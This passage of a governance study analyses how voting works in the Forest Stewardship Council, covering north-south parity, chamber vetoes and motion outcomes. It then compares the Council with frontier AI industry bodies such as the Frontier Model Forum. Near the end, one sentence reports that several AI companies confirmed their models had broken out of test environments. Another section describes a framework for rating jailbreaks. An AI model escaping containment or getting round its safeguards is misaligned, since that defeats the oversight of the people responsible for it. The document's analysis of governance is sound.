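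However, the estimates of lost area are forecasts by people inside the system, and companies have an interest in exaggerating how close they are to leaving. Market power also works in the NGOs' favour. Campaigns aimed at retailers first brought timber companies into the FSC. In 2007 the FSC dropped APP after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, as Mongabay recounts, and no Assembly vote was needed. APRIL has committed to a long and presumably expensive remedy process to get back in, which suggests that the label has some value to its customers.

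NGO votes probably matter most where large buyers insist on the FSC label, because companies there cannot easily leave the FSC when they lose a vote. If buyers will accept any label or none, companies can leave more easily, and NGOs may win a strict rule that applies to very little forest.

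## Checking whether southern members gained influence

Southern members hold half the votes in every chamber of the FSC, although most of the forest it certifies is in the north. The argument for this split is that people who live with forests should have a say in the rules, and many of them live in poorer countries. If every member had an equal vote, richer countries would dominate, because their companies and NGOs can more easily afford to join. Giving north and south equal weight corrects for this.

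Such rules are a kind of affirmative action, and the political scientist Klaus Dingwerth called them "affirmative procedures" in a 2008 article on the FSC. Pattberg (2006), in *Private Governance and the South*, argued that private rule-making bodies give southern actors new ways to gain influence. These opportunities don't guarantee influence, so southern members have to pass the same test as the NGOs.

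### Where the forests are

According to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region have about 2.2 billion hectares of forest between them, a little over half of the world's total. But they have only about a quarter of the forest that FSC certifies. The table compares the latest figures with FSC's figures for October 2012 (FSC, 2012).

| Region | Certified in 2012 (million hectares) | Certified in 2025 (million hectares) | Share of 2025 total |
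|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 70.6 | 66.2 | 38.6% |
| North America | 67.0 | 60.3 | 35.2% |
| Latin America | 11.7 | 19.9 | 11.6% |
| Asia-Pacific | 8.1 | 13.8 | 8.1% |
| Africa | 7.2 | 11.2 | 6.5% |
| Total | 164.6 | 171.4 | 100% |

These regions only roughly match the FSC's division between north and south. Europe includes Türkiye and Bulgaria, which the FSC counts as southern, while the Asia-Pacific region includes Australia, New Zealand and Japan, which it counts as northern. The 2012 figure for Latin America may also leave out Mexico.

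Half the votes is a generous share for the south if votes should follow certified area, but about right if they should follow forest area. Forest area seems the better measure. A rule that suits tropical forests badly will keep them uncertified, so allocating votes by certified area would give southern members less say over changing that rule. Only 13.5 million hectares of certified forest, or 8% of the certified area, are tropical.

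Since 2012, the certified area has grown by about two thirds in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and shrunk by 8% in Europe and North America. Southern members may have won rules that suit them better, but there are other explanations. Europe's decline is probably largely due to the FSC's withdrawal from Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Africa's certified area grew by 18% in 2025, but much of the increase came from a few very large concessions. The Republic of the Congo added 586,330 hectares that year and now has almost a third of the continent's certified forest.

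Southern countries can also benefit from certification without having influenced its rules. The FSC's report describes a study of 70 countries by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, which found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. That would be a good reason to certify more southern forest, but the result could have been the same if northern members had written all the rules.

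A member's country is also only a rough guide to whether that member lives in or near a forest. Nine Canadian First Nations and Sweden's national Sámi association count as northern members. The southern members include the Brazilian branch of the chemical company BASF and Timothy Synnott, the FSC's first executive director, who is a member in Mexico. Latvia is classed as southern, but its neighbours Estonia and Lithuania are northern.

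### Which side has the numbers

FSC (2025) listed 1,280 members on 31 July 2025. By a count of that list, 774 are southern and 506 northern, and the south has more members in every chamber. Southern members would have 60% of the votes if each member had an equal vote, so parity between north and south now gives them less voting weight.

The headcount is misleading, though, because 490 of the southern members are individuals, compared with 157 of the northern ones. Individuals' votes are capped, so organisations hold most of the voting weight, and the north has 349 of them to the south's 284. Northern organisations outnumber southern ones by 239 to 175 in the economic chamber and by 63 to 40 in the environmental chamber, while southern organisations lead by 69 to 47 in the social chamber. The worry about northern numbers is therefore still justified for companies and environmental groups,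 but not for social groups.

We also cannot tell from the 2025 figures who would have joined without parity. Southern individuals are very unlikely to have joined for their votes, which carry very little weight, but southern organisations might have stayed away if they had expected to be outvoted.

Headcount matters in the unweighted survey that set the order of debate before the 2025 Assembly. If every member had answered, 60% of the responses would have come from the south. The survey may therefore help southern members, depending on how many southern individuals take part.

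### What parity does to one vote

If the whole membership has 100,000 points of voting power, each sub-chamber gets 16,667. Individuals make up more than a tenth of every sub-chamber, so the limit on their votes applies in all of them. In each sub-chamber, individuals share 1,667 points and organisations share 15,000.

| Sub-chamber | Organisations | Points each | Individuals | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
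| Economic north | 239 | 63 | 67 | 25 |
| Economic south | 175 | 86 | 190 | 9 |
| Social north | 47 | 319 | 48 | 35 |
| Social south | 69 | 217 | 113 | 15 |
| Environmental north | 63 | 238 | 42 | 40 |
| Environmental south | 40 | 375 | 187 | 9 |

If the environmental chamber had no northern and southern halves, each of its 103 organisations would have 291 points. Parity between the halves raises a southern organisation's vote by 29% and cuts a northern one's by 18%. In the economic chamber, a southern company gains 18%, but a southern social group loses 16%, because parity favours whichever half has fewer organisations. Southern individuals do worst. In the environmental chamber, a southern individual has less than a quarter of a northern individual's vote.

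As a side effect, a few organisations can hold a large share of the vote. The 40 southern environmental organisations make up 3% of the membership but hold 15% of the total vote. With seven of their northern counterparts, they would have exactly half of the environmental chamber's vote, enough to stop any motion. Five of the 40 are WWF offices. Together with 16 northern WWF offices, they hold 5.7% of the total vote, more than members need to call a General Assembly. The WWF offices are separate members and may disagree, but they can coordinate more easily than 21 unrelated groups.

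Companies can multiply their votes by registering several parts of the business. Suzano, a Brazilian pulp producer, has nine memberships in the southern economic sub-chamber, seven of them in Brazil. Together they have 771 points, more than eight times what Suzano would have as a single member. Northern groups also have southern branches. CHEP, a pallet company with an Australian parent, has six memberships in the same sub-chamber. The Danish certifier Preferred by Nature has seven, under its former name, NEPCon. These 13 are a small part of the 175 memberships, but their votes count as southern even if someone in a northern head office decides how to cast them.

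Parity between north and south also does not balance the countries within the south. Brazil has about 70 of the 175 southern economic organisations, and so more than a third of that sub-chamber's vote. India has about a quarter of the southern social organisations, including a union of colliery workers. Cameroon, Gabon and the two Congos have only about ten organisations across all three chambers, with less than 2% of the total vote. Many people from these countries have joined, but nearly all as individuals. The rules on intact forest matter a great deal in the Congo Basin, so these countries' small share of the vote seriously weakens the claim that parity gives a say to those who live with the forests.

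### Parity outside the ballot

Parity extends beyond the Assembly vote to the Board, where southern members hold half of the seats and have recently served as chair. Stuart Valintine, who chaired the Board at the time of the Panama Assembly, is a southern economic member from Zimbabwe. His successor, Amanda Andrade, is a southern environmental member from Brazil.

But someone still has to write a motion, explain it and win support for it. Andreas Reinhardt of the University of Magdeburg examined this work for the FSC's Board in *FSC Governance Review 2.0* (2019), which members had requested in a 2017 motion. He drew on 2,043 survey responses and 114 interviews with members, staff, directors and certificate holders. He found that the three-chamber system was still the FSC's main strength, but that the social chamber and the southern sub-chambers had relatively weak positions because they had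 fewer resources and were less well coordinated. Large members found it easier to market their motions.

One southern social member told him that "for the members of the North it is easier to do everything", including presenting and discussing motions. The member also said the south was slower to organise and less practised at writing motions. These are perceptions, like those in Boström's interviews a decade earlier, and the review includes no count of the motions each side drafted or won. Still, the two sets of interviews had similar findings, and Reinhardt's sample was much larger.

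This evidence fits a finding in *De jure and de facto inclusivity in global governance* (Taggart and Haug, 2024) that formal inclusion does not by itself guarantee meaningful inclusion. The paper studied the Global Partnership for Effective Development Cooperation, an aid forum that gives southern states parity in its governance. An aid forum differs from a body that certifies timber, so the study cannot establish how large the gap between formal and meaningful inclusion is in the FSC.

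The 2014 vote on intact forests is probably the clearest case in which southern members had voting power without influence. Greenpeace's motion got more than 70% in every chamber, which required over 40% of the southern vote in each, even if every northern member voted for it. Southern members could therefore have stopped it by voting together. Many members in tropical countries supported it because, as Davies found, they expected a milder rule.

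An FSC staff member told Reinhardt it was "quite shocking" that southern members had approved a motion that directly affected tropical forests. The staff member blamed Greenpeace's marketing and poor analysis of the motion's regional impact. But southern members do not have the single shared interest that this explanation assumes. A conservation group in Gabon may want strict protection for the same forest that a Gabonese concession holder wants to log, and some southern members surely voted yes sincerely. Those who misunderstood the motion's effects needed better information before the vote, which extra voting weight could not provide.

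Northern members also did much to set the agenda on this subject, proposing both the 2014 motion and its 2025 replacement, although a southern company seconded the first. Tropical companies may well have pushed for the replacement, but a Dutch university proposed it.

Reinhardt recommended training members to write motions, which should help the south most. He also suggested handling some concerns without motions and choosing about 15 priority proposals well before each Assembly. Southern members would then have fewer texts to study and more time to study them. But they might find it harder to get their own ideas onto a short list if better-organised members had theirs ready first, so the benefit depends on who chooses the proposals. Reinhardt wanted the regions to help choose them, along with the chambers and the Board.

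### What happened to southern motions

One southern demand has come up at two consecutive Assemblies. Motion 59/2021 proposed developing FSC's network in the Global South by establishing national offices there and enabling members to participate more. FSC lists it among the motions that did not pass. Motion 14/2025, on the same subject, had a softer title about encouraging and enabling members to engage in setting up new offices. It is not among the 16 motions that passed in Panama.

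National offices matter because they organise local members and help them write national standards. Europe already has 17 national partners, the newest in Bulgaria. The FSC counts Bulgaria as southern, so it could claim to have opened a new office in the south, but the motion's proposers presumably had tropical countries in mind.

Motion 02/2025, to make Portuguese an official FSC language, did not pass either. About 140 members, more than a tenth of the total, are in Brazil, and they have to follow drafts and debates in a foreign language or pay for translation. Making Portuguese official would have added a permanent cost for every document. Spanish- and French-speaking members in the south would have gained nothing from it, so southern members may well have been divided.

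Members passed Motion 38/2025, on developing markets for communities and smallholders in tropical countries. In the previous round, Motion 25/2020, on promoting small community forest enterprises, and Motion 24/2020, on promoting certification in tropical protected areas, had both failed. Members also passed a 2025 motion on widening the FSC's landscape approach to include diverse woodlands, after a similarly titled motion had failed in the earlier round. These woodlands seem likely to include Africa's dry forests, so this may be a southern gain that took two attempts.

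The limited record is consistent with members supporting southern forest businesses but being unwilling to pay for permanent institutions in the south. More sales of certified tropical wood would suit retailers and northern NGOs as well as smallholders, while a new office or official language costs the whole organisation money every year. Of the three 2025 motions on Portuguese, southern offices and tropical markets, one passed. That is close to the overall rate in Panama, where 16 of the 42 motions on FSC's list passed, so southern proposals did not obviously do worse than others.

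Titles also don't show who proposed a motion, what it would have cost, or whether southern members supported it. Motion 14/2025 might have failed because northern members objected to the expense, southern members preferred strong regional offices, or the Assembly never reached it. A motion that passed might only instruct staff to continue work they were already doing. The FSC had 211 community certificates at the end of 2025, 44.5% more than a year earlier, but nearly all of that growth must have come before Motion 38 could have had any effect.

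The FSC could answer some of these questions without publishing the full texts. Its vote counters need to know each voter's sub-chamber to weight the ballot, so they could report the northern and southern results separately. The most informative results would be for motions on which the northern and southern majorities disagreed.

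## Telling deadlock from delay

FSC members vote down more than half of the motions that reach them. Many of these fail because most members oppose them, and others fail at one Assembly and pass at the next. Some failures do show that the organisation is stuck, as disappointed proposers often conclude.

### What would count as a deadlock

Deadlock is a lasting failure to decide a matter that most members want decided. Checking for it requires defining "most" and "lasting". Two thirds of the total vote is a reasonable threshold for "most", because the FSC already requires that much support from the whole membership. "Lasting" should mean across at least two Assemblies, since a single defeat may only mean that the proposers wrote a clumsy text or spoke to too few companies beforehand.

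A matter is deadlocked if a proposal wins two thirds of the total vote but one chamber blocks it, the same thing happens at the next Assembly, and neither the Board nor a working group settles the matter in between.

| Outcome | Signs in the votes | Signs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Two thirds in favour at two Assemblies, with one chamber against each time | The old rule stays and members keep trying to change it |
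| Delay | One such defeat, or no vote for lack of time | Members or the Board later adopt much the same proposal |
| Rejection on its merits | Less than half of the total vote in favour | The proposers give up or lose again |
| Weak compromise | A comfortable win | The adopted text leaves out the part that opponents would have had to pay for |

This test can miss a deadlock in which members agree that a rule is bad but disagree about the replacement, so that no single proposal gets near two thirds. By 2025 the dispute over intact forests was partly like this. Votes on individual motions cannot reveal it, but a survey that asked members whether they wanted to keep the present rule could.

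### Counting passes and failures

The last three rounds of voting produced similar results.

| Assembly | Voted on | Passed | Failed | Share passed | Never voted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 43% | 5 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 39 | 18 | 21 | 46% | About 18 |
| 2025 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 44% | 6 |

The 2017 figures come from FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017). For 2025, Dominic Robinson, head of the certifier Soil Association Certification, reports the same totals that FSC's lists imply. The middle row is less certain. FSC lists 21 failed motions for the two sessions and separately reports that three passed online in 2021 and 15 in Bali. But FSC (2023) counts only 14 for Bali, perhaps because it left out half of a motion that members had split in two. FSC had 48 motions waiting for Bali and published results for 30. Members never voted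 on the other 18 or so, some of which the proposers had probably withdrawn.

The membership passes more than 40% of its motions, so it is not completely deadlocked. But the pass rate is little evidence about any particular issue, because it counts an update to the terminology in the statutes the same as the reversal of the 80% rule on intact forests. It also depends on which motions are submitted. If the economic chamber became harder to win over, proposers might submit safer motions, and the pass rate could stay the same while important disputes went unresolved.

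Withdrawals complicate the count further. In 2017 members submitted 71 motions and withdrew 31, 22 of them during the Assembly. The 15 that passed were 21% of those submitted, about half the pass rate among motions put to a vote. But a withdrawn motion isn't necessarily lost. Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace, who wrote the Mongabay commentary about the "red sea", recalls that members combined a set of motions on smallholders and communities into one, which won unanimous support.

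### Which chambers voted no

The 2017 results also show where opposition came from. Members voted by raising cards when the outcome was clear, and by weighted ballot when it was unclear or someone requested a ballot. FSC gives chamber percentages for 16 ballots, 12 of them on motions that failed.

| Chambers without a majority in favour | Failed motions |
|---|---|
| Economic only | 5 |
| Environmental only | 1 |
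| Economic and environmental | 4 |
| Environmental and social | 1 |
| None | 1 |

The economic chamber opposed nine of the 12 motions, the environmental chamber six and the social chamber one. The NGOs' complaint about a company veto is accurate for the five motions that only the economic chamber opposed, four of which had two thirds of the total vote. Four other motions would have failed even with the companies' support, because the environmental chamber also opposed them. The social chamber had the most reason to be frustrated, since it supported 11 of the 12.

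Only one motion, on the FSC's relations with governments, failed solely because of the two-thirds rule. It won 55.5% of the economic vote, 56.7% of the environmental vote and 80.0% of the social vote, an average of 64.1%.

Rosoman read the economic chamber's block voting as "a vote for no change", meant mainly to keep costs down. The tallies support this reading for the motions he names, such as one on publishing maps of certified forests. But the NGOs stopped Motion 8, which the companies favoured. It would have limited the FSC to three working groups at a time, among other changes to its consultations. It won 69% of the economic vote but about 38% of the environmental vote and 40% of the social vote. Working groups write the rules, so many NGOs probably saw the limit as a way of slowing down new rules.

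For 2022 the available tallies come mainly from Earthsight, which chose motions relevant to its own criticisms. It says the economic chamber vetoed three of these motions, but one, on the culture at the FSC's headquarters, won only 52% of the total vote. Even if the economic chamber had split evenly, the motion would have reached only about 59% and still failed.

### Six motions with two thirds of the vote

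The published tallies include six motions that won two thirds of the total vote but failed because of the economic chamber alone. There may be others, because the FSC published no chamber tallies for the motions that failed in 2025.

| Motion | Total in favour | Economic vote in favour | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19/2017, a strategy on forest restoration | 67.5% | 33.5% | Members voted in 2025 that the FSC should certify restoration |
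| 25/2017, public digital boundaries of certified forests | 73.9% | 41.8% | Members passed a motion for a digital map in 2021 |
| 27/2017, guidelines on humane animal management | 69.0% | 35.0% | A similar motion failed in 2022, and another got no vote in 2025 |
| 38/2017, expert advice on Indigenous Cultural Landscapes | 78.4% | 47.5% | Members passed a weaker motion the same week and a stronger one in 2022 |
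| 30/2020, tracking volumes of certified wood | 74% | 46% | Members passed a plan for such a system in 2025 |
| 54/2021, certified wood in companies that advertise a certificate | 69% | 26% | Of two related motions in 2025, one failed and one got no vote |

Members later passed motions on four of the six subjects, so most of these defeats look like delays. The restoration motion won only a third of the economic chamber's vote in 2017, which suggests that even heavy opposition can fade. Companies may have changed their minds once restoration became something they could sell. FSC reports that in 2022 members voted to let companies use its ecosystem service claims towards their net-zero targets.

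A motion that passes later may also be weaker than the original proposal. The 2017 motion on boundaries would have required certificate holders, except smallholders and communities, to keep digital maps of their forests. The FSC would have published these maps, with exceptions for sensitive information. The FSC describes the 2021 motion only as compiling a digital map of certified forests worldwide. Outsiders cannot read the text, so they cannot tell whether it requires companies to hand over their boundaries. Greenpeace International, one of the FSC's best-known members, wanted such maps and announced its departure five months after the 2017 vote, possibly because of the delay.

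Members first reached only a weak compromise on Indigenous Cultural Landscapes, the FSC's term for Indigenous Peoples' territories. Motion 38 would have had a group of experts, some of them Indigenous, develop the concept and report to the Board before the next Assembly. It failed, 2.5 points short of half the economic chamber's vote. Members then passed Motion 71, a one-sentence statement that the FSC supports these landscapes and respects free, prior and informed consent in intact forests. It set no task or deadline. Five years later, a motion on intact forests required the FSC to recognise the territories.

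The other two subjects are the most likely cases of deadlock. The 2017 motion on animals proposed only guidelines, with a preference for non-lethal methods where they work. Its supporters apparently withdrew one version of a follow-up in the next round and lost the vote on another. In 2025 they presented the idea as a way to make the FSC brand more marketable, but the Assembly did not vote on that version. Without a tally of the 2022 vote, outsiders can't tell whether most members still wanted the change.

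The low priority of the 2025 motion suggests that interest had faded, though the change in procedure may also have contributed. In 2017 each chamber ranked the motions and the Assembly took up the top remaining motion from each in turn, so a demand that mattered greatly to one chamber could reach the floor. In the 2025 survey, it competed with everyone's priorities at once.

Judging by their titles, the later motions closest to the 2022 motion on advertised certificates concerned the share of certified products that companies sell and the supplies they buy for internal use. If the motion on the share of certified products also received two thirds of the vote, the subject meets the test for deadlock.

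### Demands that came back

Some proposals returned with less threatening wording. The 2020 motion on volume tracking was titled "Implementation of system wide volume tracking system". Kingfisher, the retail group that owns B&Q, submitted the 2025 version. According to Robinson, supporters of the 2025 version ultimately want every chain-of-custody certificate holder to report each sale of FSC-labelled material online, including its volume and species, and the customer to confirm it. But that version only requires the FSC to assess the costs, data security and effects on participants, then draw up a roadmap with a target date of 2030.

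The economic chamber had narrowly rejected the original, so supporters needed only about another 4% of its vote. They may have won it by postponing the expensive part, and having a large retailer as proposer presumably helped. If the system is running by 2030, members will have waited about eight years since the defeat in Bali. If companies use the assessment to argue that tracking costs too much, the vote in Panama will have been a weak compromise.

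Other proposals changed less before passing. Members rejected a statutory motion on virtual Assemblies in October 2021, during an Assembly held online, and approved virtual and hybrid meetings in 2025. The delay did little harm because the FSC let members vote remotely in 2022 without the formal rule. The motion to add French as an official language narrowly failed in the economic and environmental chambers in 2017 and passed in 2022 under the same title.

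The woodland motion that failed in 2022 passed in 2025 with the same central idea, a wider landscape approach, but with a new title that put climate investment first. Robinson explains that the motion would make certification and ecosystem service claims more accessible to managers of wooded areas not used mainly for timber. Companies had less reason to object to the FSC gaining customers than to taking on new duties.

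The demands that failed twice mostly had weaker support from the start. A motion on certification in protected areas won 48.5% of the vote in 2017, and a similar one failed in 2021. The proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber won only 27.1% in 2017, with 6.6% of the economic vote, 14.2% of the environmental vote and 60.5% of the social vote. By the test used here, members rejected it on its merits that year. Interholco reports that the members who debated it again in 2025 strongly supported Indigenous rights but worried about complicating the system. The FSC has published no tallies for the motions on national offices in the Global South, which also failed twice.

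More time to negotiate does not always help. In 2021, proposers postponed three of the 12 motions planned for the online session because members could not agree on the wording, according to ATIBT's *FSC General Assembly 2021/2022* (2021). All three failed a year later. Some delay has nothing to do with the chambers. The pandemic delayed the 2020 Assembly, so proposers who lost in 2017 waited four or five years for another vote.

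### Motions that pass and then stall

A count of passed motions doesn't show whether the FSC carried them out. ATIBT reports that by October 2021 the FSC had fully implemented only five of the 15 motions passed in 2017. At the 2011 Assembly, the head of Imaflora, a Brazilian NGO, had already told members that three years sometimes went by without any news of a motion, and that staff changed some motions along the way or never carried them out. According to Preferred by Nature, members voted by a large majority for his motion to ensure implementation, but the FSC had no system for matching the work that motions required to the resources available.

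The protocol for sorting members into chambers is an example. Members voted in 2017 that a written protocol must guide the Board in doubtful cases, but they did not agree on what to base it on until 2025.

A more serious case concerns the auditors, whom the forest companies pay directly. In 2017 members voted for an independent review of the integrity of auditing, with majorities of 65% in the economic chamber and more than 90% in the other two. Earthsight, which obtained the resulting report, says it acknowledged the threat from this payment system and recommended further research. At the 2021 session the FSC cited the risk of low uptake and higher certification costs, and left the issue unresolved. Earthsight is hostile to the FSC, but the outcome is consistent with the motion's wording, which required the FSC to look for problems and propose solutions but did not commit members to any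 particular one. Motions on integrity in certification and on auditors' expertise both failed in 2025. The 2017 vote would count as a success in a tally of passed motions, though the members never decided who should pay the auditors.

Members' motions show frustration with the process. Judging by the titles FSC lists for 2025, 18 of the 42 motions concerned how the organisation runs itself. Only five of the 16 of these that came to a vote passed, compared with 11 of the 20 on other subjects. One that failed proposed a third governance review, subtitled "Fit for Purpose". Members had supported the previous review in 2017, and many probably doubted that another report would change much, though they may have rejected it because they were content. Companies complain as well. Finnish Forest Industries' *FSC General Assembly in Panama* describes a sense of heavy bureaucracy and calls for more focus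 instead of further expansion.

### Whom delay favours

When a motion fails, the existing rule stays in force. Delay therefore favours whoever is content with that rule, and a veto is most useful to members who would rather keep the rule than accept any change on offer.

The double threshold protected NGOs in one dispute and obstructed them in another. The strict 1994 cut-off for plantations lasted until 2022 because companies could not change it without a majority of the environmental vote. There was no strict rule on tracing wood, so the economic chamber could keep the looser system by voting no.

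The FSC's basic requirements would probably have been milder if it had given companies a veto before writing them. The first Principles and Criteria date from 1994, when companies held a quarter of the vote. By the time companies had a veto, they needed the NGOs' consent to weaken those rules.

Companies do not all want the same thing, though. Rosoman accuses FSC-certified pulp and paper companies of resisting in 2017 an easier route to certification for plantations on cleared land, because it would have let in their competitors. A strict rule can protect a company that already meets it, so that company may vote with the environmental groups for commercial reasons. This makes it hard to tell from a chamber's vote total who is holding up a change and why.

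A veto also protects only the wording of a rule. Members who wanted to keep the 80% rule on intact forests had a strong position in the Assembly, but the Board could grant exemptions between meetings and certifiers could fail to enforce the rule. Interholco described this period as a stalemate. Supporters of the rule could dispute that, because the members had decided the matter in 2014 and companies were waiting for them to give way.

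### Deadlines for national groups

A motion can change whom delay favours by setting an outcome that applies if there is no agreement. Greenpeace's 2014 motion set an 80% default for countries that had no standard for intact forests by the end of 2016. Without it, a company that disliked the proposed figure could have kept talking indefinitely under the old, vague rule. The default let environmental members wait and gave companies a reason to settle.

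In Canada the chambers were still negotiating as the deadline approached, and the Board had the default clause loosened. Lateness alone does not make the talks a deadlock, and the deadline did put pressure on the companies. But the companies could avoid reaching an agreement with Canadian environmental groups because the Board could soften the consequence of failing to agree.

Other countries have taken much longer, and six national standards still had no threshold for intact forest in July 2025. The cause may be a lack of money or staff rather than deadlock. The delay still has the same effect on the forests as a veto, because companies there can keep working under the old standard.

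Members have not settled how far the international body should overrule slow or lenient national groups. A 2017 motion on keeping national standards ambitious never came to a vote. In the next round, one motion proposed calibrating national standards against each other and another proposed respecting the national groups' proposals. FSC lists both motions, but neither appears among its results.

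## Judging who decides in frontier AI industry bodies

Much of the FSC's delay comes from needing the consent of groups that want different things. An organisation can avoid this by admitting only one kind of member, as developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have mostly done. Their main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, consists of six companies, three of which (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) are planning another body to set standards for testing AI models. The same questions apply to these bodies as to the FSC: who may join, who votes, who sets the agenda, who pays and who can block a decision. Outsiders can answer fewer of them for the AI bodies, because the companies have published nothing as detailed as the FSC's statutes and motion lists.

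### Who may join the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The six were still the members at the end of 2025, when the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) listed one director from each. The Forum writes guidance on managing the most severe risks from AI, supports safety research and runs a channel for members to warn each other of threats. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, though it says it does not lobby.

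The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements for applicants. They must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They need a safety record that includes publishing guidelines for evaluating risks, supporting outside research, and having a review process that can delay or suspend a model's release. They must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

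Under the Frontier Model Forum's capability test, a general-purpose model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. According to a Mozilla estimate in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a little over four months behind the leading closed American models in September 2026. A developer that far behind would almost certainly still outperform every year-old model. Several Chinese companies could therefore pass the capability test, and their admission would depend on the safety test.

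The Forum does not appear to have published who judges applications. If its board judges them, existing members decide whether to admit their competitors, much as FSC members decide whose applications to support. Members could legitimately use the safety test to refuse a careless company, but they could also use it to keep out a company they don't want for other reasons.

An NGO could not pass the capability test however much it knew about AI, and neither could a trade union or a hospital that only buys AI products. Even the FSC's economic chamber is broader, since it includes retailers as well as logging companies. The Forum resembles an FSC that has only an economic chamber, with most of the buyers left out of it.

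### Who votes, who pays and who sets the agenda

Representatives of the member companies form an operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. Four of the six directors listed in the 2025 report had job titles in policy or global affairs. The other two were Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director of AI and machine learning at Amazon's cloud business.

The Forum does not seem to have published the board's voting rule either. If the six directors have equal votes, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both require four votes, so three companies could block a decision. If the board requires unanimity, one company could. People outside the six companies have no vote under any of these rules.

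Blocking matters less in the Forum than in the FSC because the Forum mostly produces advice. A company that dislikes an issue brief can ignore it without losing anything comparable to an FSC certificate. But the advice can influence later regulation. In May 2025, for example, the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A government that needs such a threshold may well start from the one companies have already written.

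Member fees fund the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. These are very small sums for companies of this size. Only organisations that pay can vote in the Forum, whereas a large company's fee gives it no extra votes in the FSC.

The companies also gained control of a fund that included other donors' money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The independent Meridian Institute managed it at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The fund has paid for useful work, including a test of whether AI models can help with practical problems in virology,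 which regulators and academics can use. Still, researchers who want one of its grants to examine these companies' models now have to apply to the companies' own association.

The four areas of work in the annual report are biology, cyber threats, the security of the AI systems themselves, and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks. It is reasonable for a body with $3 million a year to concentrate on a few subjects, but other people might have chosen different ones. The membership rules require companies to acknowledge societal risks, yet none of the four areas covers, for example, jobs or discrimination. None deals specifically with AI systems that escape human control, either. According to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments. Outsiders can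 suggest that the Forum write a standard on containment, but they have no equivalent of an FSC motion.

### The advisory board

The founders originally promised outsiders a role. In its launch announcement, the Frontier Model Forum said it would set up an advisory board over the coming months, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. It also planned to consult civil society and governments within weeks. On 25 October 2023, when the Forum appointed Meserole, Reuters (2023) reported that the advisory board would follow "in the coming months".

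In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's website still described its advisory board in the future tense, as a global board that would include leaders from academia and civil society. By September 2026 that sentence was gone but the sentences around it had hardly changed, so someone probably removed it on purpose. The 2025 annual report thanks outside experts and partners but does not mention an advisory board.

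The board probably never met. There is no public record of a meeting or an appointment, and the Forum would have had good reason to name any well-known academics and campaigners it had recruited. It may have dropped the idea because the members disagreed about whom to invite, or because nobody had time to organise it, but it does not seem to have given a reason.

An advisory board would not have had a vote, so its absence does not change who makes the decisions. It would have given a few named outsiders an early look at the Forum's plans and a position from which to object or resign in public. FERN and Greenpeace International drew a good deal of attention to their complaints by leaving the FSC, but outsiders have no Forum board to resign from.

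The Forum does consult outsiders in other ways. Its biology group meets every two months with internal and external biosafety experts. The Forum also joined a consortium that the US government set up to develop methods for measuring AI safety. In *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, it called multi-stakeholder processes "vital for developing safe and trustworthy AI". However, the outsiders in the biology group advise on a subject that the members have already chosen.

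### Commenting on the jailbreak framework

A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting an AI model to do something its safeguards should prevent. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, and invited public comment until 21 December. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a shared scale should keep companies from spending time on minor problems before they fix dangerous ones.

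Assessors score each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the capability score limits how far the others can move the final rating up or down. A jailbreak scores zero on capability if an attacker could do the same thing with existing tools. For example, criminals already sell services that knock websites offline, so a jailbreak that only helps with this would score zero. The same jailbreak could also score lower in 2028 than in 2026 because other tools have caught up.

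This is sensible for a company deciding which vulnerability to fix first. Someone defending a small hospital's computers might disagree, since a jailbreak that makes a familiar attack slightly cheaper could still lead to more attacks on the hospital. The disagreement is partly about whose losses should count.

The person at the hospital can email comments to the Forum, which says it will review them "in consultation with our members" and incorporate relevant input in an updated version. The companies whose products the scale will rate therefore help decide which comments are relevant. In its invitation, the Forum does not commit to publishing the comments or explaining why it rejected any of them. An environmental or social member of the FSC who dislikes a draft can also comment, and can then seek a place in the drafting group or vote on a motion about the subject.

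Outsiders can still check whether comments have any influence by comparing the first version with the next one, just as they can compare NGOs' requests with the FSC's rules. Commenters should publish their own submissions to make this possible, since the Forum may not.

Members had much more influence on the first version. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to a scale that Anthropic had proposed in July 2026, though the site had no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write the new one. Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked the security experts across the member companies "who put this together". The Forum's announcement also quotes favourable comments from representatives of every member except Meta. Three of those five representatives, from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, were on the Forum's board in 2025.

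### The planned standards authority

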